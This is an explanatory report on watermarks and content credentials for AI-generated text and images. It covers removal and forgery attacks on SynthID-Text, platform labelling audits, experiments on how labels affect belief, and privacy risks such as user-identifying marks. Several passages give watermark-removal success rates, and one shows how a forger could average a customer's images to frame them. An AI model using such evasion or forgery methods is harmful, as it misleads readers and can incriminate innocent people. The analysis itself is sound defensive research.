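All these calculations assume that nobody has tampered with the text. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, ETH Zurich, 2024) reports tests of Google's method on an open model, with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. More than 90% of attempts to paraphrase marked text produced a good paraphrase in which the detector no longer found the watermark. Attempts to forge the watermark succeeded between 4% and 15% of the time.

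Paraphrasing mostly causes missed watermarks and has less effect on the reliability of flags. Suppose one text in ten had originally been marked and paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 90% to 10%. The detector would miss nine out of ten marked texts, but about 92% of its flags would still be right.

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, detected 89.5% of marked 200-token passages after paraphrasing. This need not contradict the ETH result, because the paraphrasing was milder and the threshold also flagged 23% of unmarked passages. At that rate, the school with 4,500 unmarked essays would get over 1,000 false flags.

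Han and colleagues also built a stronger scheme by adding a second signal that depends on the text's meaning and so changes less when the wording changes. It raised the F1 score by 11.1% on average. This score combines the share of marked texts that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. However, they tested the scheme against weaker paraphrasing than the ETH team used. Meaning-based watermarks also need an extra language model and can make the writing less varied.

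For images, the nearest comparable figure comes from an August 2026 test of AI companies' own detectors by the online publication Indicator and the human-rights organisation WITNESS. Six of the 13 companies had a dedicated public detector, and only one of the six recognised every image its company's tool had made. The EBU also cites a July Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

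*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark can withstand every attempt at removal if two assumptions hold. The person removing it must be able to judge whether one version is as good as another, and to make changes that often preserve quality and can eventually lead to many different good answers. That person can then obtain an unmarked output of equal quality with limited computing power and without knowing the secret key.

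The theorem requires only that quality stay the same, so the content can change. A cheating student needs an essay that will earn the same grade, even if it makes different points. The assumptions are harder to meet for someone who needs particular words or a picture of a particular scene. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves. They still see a use for weaker watermarks, which can make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient but will not stop a determined person.

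Forgery is a different threat because it undermines marks that a detector does find. A forger could make a company appear responsible for text its model did not generate. If a watermark identified individual customers, a forger could incriminate one of them. A guilty person could also claim that someone else had forged the mark.

Investigators may be able to test such a claim. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) found that forgers who learn a watermark from samples of a model's output leave statistical traces that genuine marked text lacks. The paper's tests become more reliable as the text gets longer, and an investigator can combine several texts from one source. The ETH team found the same kind of traces in a set of 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text. The tests would not help if somebody leaked the secret key, because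 the forger could then add the watermark exactly as the developer does.

### Who should be able to run the detector?

A detector is most useful to the public when anyone can run it, but people who want to remove a mark can then use it to check whether they have succeeded. For many text watermarks, the detector also needs the same secret key that the developer uses to add the watermark, and publishing that key would let anyone forge the watermark.

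A company can keep the key on its own servers and let people submit content for checking. This protects the key, but outsiders have to trust the company's answers, and a persistent user can still submit altered copies to see whether the mark is detected. Limiting the number of checks slows that user but also hinders a newsroom or platform with thousands of files to examine. Secrecy is only a partial defence, since Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies even when the key stays secret.

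Content credentials avoid the conflict, because nobody can forge a signature with the public key that checks it. Researchers have designed text watermarks that are similarly hard to forge, but Gloaguen and colleagues report that these sacrifice other useful properties and that this has prevented their practical adoption.

Developers mostly restrict text detectors more tightly than image detectors. This is reasonable while text watermarks remain so easy to lose, but it leaves most teachers and readers unable to check a suspicious passage. Access to the other detectors is also incomplete. In the August census, seven of the 13 companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector, which Indicator described as a seeming breach of the new laws. The EU's extension for existing systems had almost four months left, but California's requirement had already taken effect.

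### Do platforms show what the marks reveal?

Most people will never run a detector, so they depend on platforms to read marks and display labels. Researchers have tested whether platforms do this by posting AI-made files and checking for labels.

In the first such audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts on five platforms, and only 169 (33%) received a correct label. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test, run in September with 17 files from ten popular tools.

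| Platform | Labelled in March (Indicator) | Labelled in September (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 uploads |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 uploads |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 uploads |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 uploads |

Labelling has probably improved, most of all on Instagram, although the two tests used different tools and the September one was small. In that test, four platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). The results depended heavily on which tool had made the file. The platforms labelled every upload from Google's Gemini, but TikTok missed both files from OpenAI.

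Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts they could and checked them for marks. Most of the original signals were gone, but those read by Google's and OpenAI's own checkers were still detectable, probably because both checkers look for watermarks as well as metadata. Only TikTok consistently added a new signal to record its own label. Someone who saves a labelled clip from another platform and reposts it elsewhere may therefore be sharing a file with less evidence of AI than the original.

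The same researchers also examined posts by other people. They searched for topics such as floods, war and Donald Trump, and three of them judged by eye which posts were AI-made or otherwise manipulated. Of 400 posts from these searches, they classified 43 as deepfakes under the EU's definition, and only 14 of the 43 had a platform label (33%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 47%). The deepfakes in their full sample had a median of 160,000 views.

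The true labelling rate could be higher or lower. The researchers counted a post only when they saw clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Their sample also leaves out fakes that the platforms had already deleted. Some labels were also hard to see. On Instagram, 40% of labels appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) rightly concludes that a missing label does not give viewers enough reason to think a post is free of AI.

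### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels make people somewhat more sceptical. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed misleading AI images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Averaged over several kinds of label, belief in the images' claims fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. That moves a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 41st percentile.

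The effect depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, a label saying "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for one saying that the image was manipulated. The plain AI label had no significant effect on people's willingness to share the post in either experiment. A platform can use a mark to identify an image as AI-made but not as misleading, so the label it can safely apply automatically is one of the weaker ones.

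Those experiments used only misleading images, so they could not show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant judged 24 posts, which combined true and false claims with AI-made and human-made images.

In an experiment, people shown a false claim with an AI image judged the claim correctly 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it was not. At that rate, labels would prevent about 28 of every 1,000 viewers from being fooled. If platforms label only a third of such posts, the average benefit falls to about nine in 1,000. The actual benefit may be smaller still, because the experiment showed a clear label to paid participants whose task was to spot false claims.

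Labels also had side effects. People who saw them were more likely than people who saw no labels to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made images, such as an old photograph presented as new. They were also less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, when it described only how the image was made.

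One group relied on the labels even though a third of the posts were labelled wrongly. An unlabelled deepfake may therefore seem more credible because other posts are labelled, which is worrying when platforms miss so many. Wrong labels can also be hard to correct. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their human-made work is labelled as AI.

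Other experiments also find that people notice labels but respond much as they would without them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved their opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average, and labels made no significant difference, even though 92% of the people shown a label believed it. These messages argued for a position rather than faking an event, so the result is better evidence about persuasion than about deception.

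*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate to a representative sample of British adults but had limited other effects. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, an experiment with videos, likewise found that labels made the videos seem less authentic without directly changing trust or willingness to share. Clark and Lewandowsky found in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that deepfakes still influenced people who had been warned that the videos were fake.

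Another reason to label content, besides preventing false beliefs, is that many people want to know how a picture was made, even if the answer does not change what they do. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 76% of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real social media, and only 14% opposed them.

### Which kinds of misuse could a mark prevent?

Marks are most useful against careless deception. In March 2026 the former French ambassador to Israel, Gérard Araud, shared a fake AI video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv. Hundreds of accounts shared it and tens of thousands of people watched it, according to *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026). Most people who pass on such a clip have no reason to remove a watermark. If the tool that made the video had added a watermark and X had displayed a label, some of them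 might have stopped to check.

Organised deception is harder to prevent, because a propaganda team can choose a tool that adds no marks. If the best tools all add marks, avoiding the marks may still slow the team down or lower the quality of its output.

**Fraud.** A mark could help an insurer detect faked photographs of car damage, since some dishonest customers will use a popular app without thinking about watermarks. It would do little for someone who hears a relative's cloned voice on the telephone, because that person has no file to check and must decide quickly. Professional fraudsters also have a strong financial reason to avoid marked tools.

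**Private abuse.** Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate can cause harm even when everybody knows the image is fake, so a label does not solve the problem. A mark might help police identify the company whose tool made the image, and that company might have account records. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that this does not work if the person ran an open-source model at home, because no provider has a record of it.

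**Cyberattacks.** Malicious code does the same damage with or without a watermark, and defenders need to know what the code does more than who wrote it. Watermarks are also hard to detect in code and in short phishing emails. An email service would need access to the restricted text detectors to scan longer emails.

Supporters of marking reply that a rule can be worthwhile without stopping the most determined people. They say most AI content comes from a few popular services, whose operators have largely agreed to mark it. The September audit supports the claim about operators, since 15 of its 17 test files had machine-readable marks. Labelling can also work well when AI services mark their output and platforms act on the marks. In the March audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC.

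That is a good argument for expecting marks to identify most ordinary AI content. The argument is weaker for harmful content, because people who intend to deceive are more likely to choose unmarked tools or remove the marks. The September results are consistent with this. Platforms labelled 61% of the researchers' own unaltered uploads but only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers found on sensitive topics. The comparison is imperfect, since some of those deepfakes were older than the current marking rules and the people who posted them had added some of the labels.

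None of these audits or experiments measured whether people commit less fraud or abuse once AI tools mark their output. The benefit to fact-checkers is clearer. Even if thousands of people share copies of a fake video that have lost the watermark, a fact-checker who finds one copy with the watermark intact can identify the tool that made the video.

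## What does marking cost in anonymity and free expression?

The risk to anonymous speech depends on what the mark contains and who can read it. A mark that records only that AI was used reveals little about the user, but one that also contains a name or an account number can be traced to a person, who might be a swindler or an employee leaking evidence of a crime.

| What the file contains | Who can find the author | What they need |
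|---|---|---|
| "AI took part" | Nobody, from the mark alone | Other evidence |
| A unique number for the file | The provider | Its own logs |
| A hidden user number | Whoever can decode it | The decoder and a list of accounts |
| A signed name | Anyone with the file | A free checking program |

Claude's watermark and file credentials contain no user data. California requires a unique identifier in each hidden disclosure, and China requires a provider to number its content. Neither law requires these codes to identify the user, but a provider that stores them with customer accounts can look up the customer when the police ask.

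### How a name gets into a file

The C2PA standard for content credentials has moved away from naming people. IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025) explains that since version 2.0, released in January 2024, the "actors" in a credential no longer include humans or organisations. The standard's default list of trusted signers is meant for hardware and software. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* adds that the assertions C2PA itself controls cannot include explicit personal information.

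But photographers and news agencies often want credit for their work. In September 2024 the Creator Assertions Working Group approved an extension, *Identity Assertion* (2024), which lets a named person or organisation sign some or all of the statements in a credential. The extension is optional, and each program's maker decides whether to switch it on by default.

The human-rights group WITNESS, which helps people film abuses, examined the dangers in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (July 2026). About thirty experts reviewed the study, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). Its lead author, Jacobo Castellanos, co-chairs C2PA's task force on threats and harms. Mike Masnick quotes from several of the study's seven fictional scenarios in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026).

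One is about a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to the credential of every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip anonymously to a press-freedom group abroad. The clip's credential contains her name, although she never used AI.

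C2PA publishes guidance on preventing accidental disclosure, but a program can ignore that guidance and still produce valid credentials.

Leaving a name out of a credential may not keep its user anonymous. In another scenario quoted by Techdirt, an organisation documenting war crimes keeps its identity out of its footage, but the credential still shows which tool it used. The organisation uses the same tool in safer countries, where it signs its work openly. A hostile government searches an index of published credentials, matches the footage to the signed work, and combines this with what it knows about where the organisation works. So few people in the region use the tool that its signature identifies them.

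Checking content can also leave a record of who checked it. If the checking program contacts an outside server, the server can record the person's internet address and approximate location, the time, and the file being checked. WITNESS says the C2PA specifications include no consent mechanism or opt-out for this. A program can check a signature embedded in a file without going online, but recovering a credential lost in a screenshot usually requires searching an outside database. Recovery makes credentials more durable, but it also makes these records more likely. The EU code calls for checking services to delete submitted content, but a log of who submitted it is a separate record.

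*When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*, by the law firm Marks & Clerk, describes a scenario in which someone is denied a job because they had verified content that the government considered ideologically suspect.

The scenarios are invented, so they show what the technology permits but not how often it happens. The filmmaker's case is the most plausible because it requires only a carelessly chosen default setting.

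### Identity as a condition of publishing

WITNESS also warns that a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. A government could do this without any change to the C2PA specifications. C2PA acknowledges the danger and notes that some governments already use laws on registering journalists to suppress dissent.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' real identities before letting them post. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular services run by one company. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in 2012, finding that it had not significantly reduced illegal posts and that it discouraged people from speaking. A rule requiring names in content credentials could do more damage, because every copy of a file could show readers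 the author's name.

### Yellow dots

Colour laser printers already put identifying marks on ordinary documents. Xerox and other manufacturers worried that people would use them to forge banknotes, so they programmed many of the machines to print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page. The dots are almost invisible in normal light. Few buyers knew about them until PC World reported on the practice in 2004.

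A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, decoded the pattern from one Xerox model. The dots formed a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows that encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The US Secret Service acknowledged that it had arranged the tracking with manufacturers. Buyers had no say, and the dots appeared on political leaflets as well as on counterfeit money.

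In June 2017 The Intercept published a scan of a leaked National Security Agency report that still contained the printer's tracking dots. Outside experts quickly read from them the printer's serial number and a printing time of 6:20 on 9 May. The FBI had already arrested a contractor, Reality Winner, and its public account relied on other evidence, namely that only six people had printed the report and that Winner had emailed the publication from a work computer. The case shows how a newsroom can unknowingly publish a source's identifying mark, although it doesn't show that the dots caught Winner.

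In 2018 researchers at TU Dresden released software that hides the code in a printed page's yellow dots by adding more dots. People had already been printing pages with these dots for decades.

Unlike printer dots, AI marking in the EU follows public rules, and the Commission's guidelines discourage marks that identify users. But even though printer dots identify only the printer, investigators can often use sales or office records to trace a printout to a person. A unique number in an AI image could be traced in the same way.

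### Watermarks with a user number

Developers could build a user number into the watermark. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* argues that existing provenance standards do little to help trace wrongdoers, and proposes embedding user-identifying information in generated content so that investigators can trace it when they detect misuse. Developers could also use Stable Signature, the method for building a watermark into an image generator, to give each customer a copy of the model with a different signature. None of the marking laws described earlier requires marks that identify the user.

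For text, a developer could give each customer a separate secret key and test a suspicious passage against all of them, but this risks accidental matches. With the green-list threshold of 4, an unmarked passage has about 3 chances in 100,000 of matching any one key. Tested against a million customers' keys, it would match about 30 innocent customers.

A stricter threshold fixes this. To keep the chance of accusing anybody at one in 1,000, each of the million tests needs a false-positive rate of one in a billion, which means a threshold of about 6. If 65% of the tokens are green, the score is 0.3 × √*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so the passage has to be

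*T* = (6 ÷ 0.3)² = 400 tokens

That is about 300 words. For 100 million customers, 500 tokens would be enough. Identifying the author of a long anonymous letter would therefore be technically feasible if the author had used such a system and had not rewritten the output.

Such a mark could also let a forger frame a customer. Suppose every picture from one customer contained the same hidden pattern, made by raising or lowering each pixel's brightness by one unit, as in the simple image scheme described earlier. A forger could estimate the pattern by averaging 100 of that customer's published pictures, which would largely cancel out the scenes. The forger would correctly guess whether a pixel had been raised or lowered only about 58% of the time. But if the forger added the guessed pattern at double strength to a new picture of a million pixels, the picture would score about 6, and a detector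 with a threshold of 4 would attribute it to the customer.

Modern watermarks are more complicated, but some can also be forged. Müller and colleagues forged one family of image watermarks using a single marked picture (*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, 2025).

A signed credential is much harder to forge, but someone who takes over an account may be able to sign files as its owner. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* adds that the C2PA check does not cover certain parts of a file, so a change there can go unnoticed. A customer wrongly blamed for a picture could use the provider's records to show that their account never made it, but this would require the provider to keep records of what everyone generated, which is itself a loss of privacy.

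### Writers who get the same mark as forgers

Masnick earlier criticised Claude's watermark for treating legitimate and harmful uses alike. A nurse who writes a complaint in Tagalog and has Claude translate it gets the same mark as someone who has Claude invent the complaint. A dyslexic student who dictates an argument and asks Claude to organise it might get that mark too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) lists this failure to distinguish between uses among the technology's main limitations.

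The mark matters because people think less of work done with AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to judge them as lazier and less competent, and observers did judge them that way. The experiments used descriptions of workers rather than detected watermarks, but a detector could reveal AI use that someone had chosen not to disclose.

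Before the EU finished its code, the trade group CCIA Europe warned that labelling everything, even "simple spell-checked emails", would make labels meaningless. The final guidelines partly addressed this objection by exempting grammar correction and translation, so Anthropic marks the nurse's translated complaint by choice, not because the law requires it.

For people who write without AI, a watermark is probably fairer than software that guesses from style whether a text is AI-written. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven such programs on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely made this mistake with essays by American eighth-graders. They tended to treat simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI. A watermark detector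 looks for a keyed pattern, so a limited vocabulary should not count against a writer in the same way.

People can misuse the results of even a good detector. In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written students' essays and withheld grades when it answered yes, although ChatGPT could not reliably tell. The university later cleared several students. A watermark would have been much better evidence, but it would not have distinguished cheating from permitted use of AI.

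Access to detectors is also unfair. According to Anthropic, educational organisations are eligible for its private preview, but individual students are not. A school might therefore use a detector to accuse a student who cannot use it to check a draft or contest the result. Schools with access should at least share the result and let the student ask for a second test.

Marking can also hurt people who leave their work unmarked. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* recognises that creators who avoid the coalition's tools for privacy reasons could be at a disadvantage when they sell their work. A human-rights worker's genuine footage might seem less credible without a credential. *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (Castellanos and Santos, 2026) argues that any new system must not create burdens of proof for the people least able to meet them.

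### What American speech law allows

The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous political writing. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down the law requiring them by seven votes to two. It reasoned that authors may have good reasons to hide their names, including fear of retaliation, and that Ohio could punish fraud directly.

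A law requiring every AI-assisted leaflet to include its author's name would be very similar to Ohio's. A hidden user number would be harder to judge, because readers could not see it. The protection also has limits, since the Court upheld rules in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) requiring the sponsors of certain election advertisements to identify themselves.

Courts already have a way to handle requests to identify anonymous speakers. Under *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3*, a 2001 New Jersey decision that other courts have drawn on, someone suing an anonymous poster must try to notify the poster and produce evidence for the claim before a judge orders disclosure. This process can apply to provider logs, because the person suing has to ask for them, but a name embedded in the file itself could be read without going to court.

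Requiring a mark that shows only that AI took part raises a different issue, because the government is making people convey a message. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising to prevent deception. But in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a rule making professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached charity. Judges are therefore likely to be stricter about a required label on a novel or a political satire than about one on an advertisement.

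Rulings on election deepfakes support that prediction. California restricted deceptive AI content about candidates but allowed parody if it carried a label in text at least as large as any other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, sued. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law, finding that the label would have filled Kohls's entire screen. The judge struck the law down in August 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii struck down that state's restrictions on election deepfakes after The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged them.

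In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against Kohls in an early challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law, but for procedural reasons. It did not decide whether the law violated free speech.

These cases are weaker evidence about hidden watermarks, which do not cover the screen or interrupt a joke. Courts also have not settled when AI output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A rule requiring hidden marks that do not identify anyone probably has the best chance of surviving a court challenge, while a rule requiring authors' names on political content probably has the worst.

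### Can the author stay out of the mark?

WITNESS supports marking despite its own warnings. It helped draft the EU code, welcomed the result, and wants the next version to go further. In its August response to the rules, WITNESS (2026) says a label should show where content came from and what has changed, while the code requires it to show only that AI made or altered the content. WITNESS also argues that the right to remain unverified matters as much as the ability to verify.

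To reconcile these aims, WITNESS (2026) proposed in its comments on the draft code requiring providers to record "system" information, such as the tool, the model and the sequence of edits. Providers would leave out personal information unless it was strictly necessary or the user chose to add it, and people could ask for its removal. The group also worried that countries without European privacy law would copy the code along with any gaps in it.

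This is a sensible default, but the two kinds of information are harder to separate than they look. In the war-crimes scenario, the name of its tool exposed the organisation, and WITNESS would make that information compulsory. Providers could reduce the danger by recording only a broad category of tool when few people use it, though this would make the history less informative.

**Opt-in identity.** If the filmmaker's software had left her name out unless she asked to include it, her clip would have been safe from that mistake. Software makers could make this change at little cost, and could also show the name again before each export. Opt-in settings protect people less when a publisher requires a name, and don't protect them at all when the law requires one.

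**Pseudonymous signing.** *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) considers a photographer who documents abuses and wants to show that they are affiliated with a news agency without revealing their name. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a government might force it to. One solution is blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1982.

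1. The photographer creates a new signing key and calculates its hash, *h*.
2. The photographer picks a secret random number, *r*, and sends the agency *h* × *r*^*e*, where *e* is part of the agency's public key. The agency can't work out *h* from this.
3. The agency confirms that the sender works for it and signs by raising the number to its private exponent, *d*. The two exponents cancel for *r*, so the result is *h*^*d* × *r*.
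4. The photographer divides by *r*, leaving *h*^*d*, which is the agency's valid signature on a key it has never seen.

All of this arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large number, which makes *d* hard to discover. Anyone can then confirm that an accredited photographer signed the picture, but even the agency cannot tell which one. If 200 of its photographers use the system, the signer could be any of them. But a photographer who is the agency's only one in the city where the picture was taken is not anonymous.

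Anonymity also has a drawback for readers. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that trust in signed content depends on trust in the signer. The agency could vouch for its staff as a group, but it could not find and dismiss a photographer who had staged a scene.

*Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) describes a registry that would store only content hashes and approximate times, not the identity of the photographer or device. It could still confirm that a picture came from a registered device. The paper acknowledges that an optional function for looking up earlier submissions would leave a record that someone might use to connect files. Photos of staged scenes would still pass the check.

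**Private detection.** Restricting detectors to approved organisations makes it harder for strangers to scan everyone's writing for AI use. But Anthropic's approved users include law enforcement, whom an anonymous critic of a government may fear most. Using a detector on a company's server also requires sending the text there, which a reporter with a leaked document might refuse to do. Running the detector on the reporter's own computer would avoid this, but detecting text watermarks such as Claude's requires a secret key that the developer cannot safely share.

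Santos and Castellanos (2026) warn in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* that other countries with weaker safeguards may copy the Act's exception for criminal investigations. They point out that official accounts, including the White House's, already post unlabelled synthetic images. A government that copied the exception and also required names in credentials could trace its critics' work and leave its own content unmarked.
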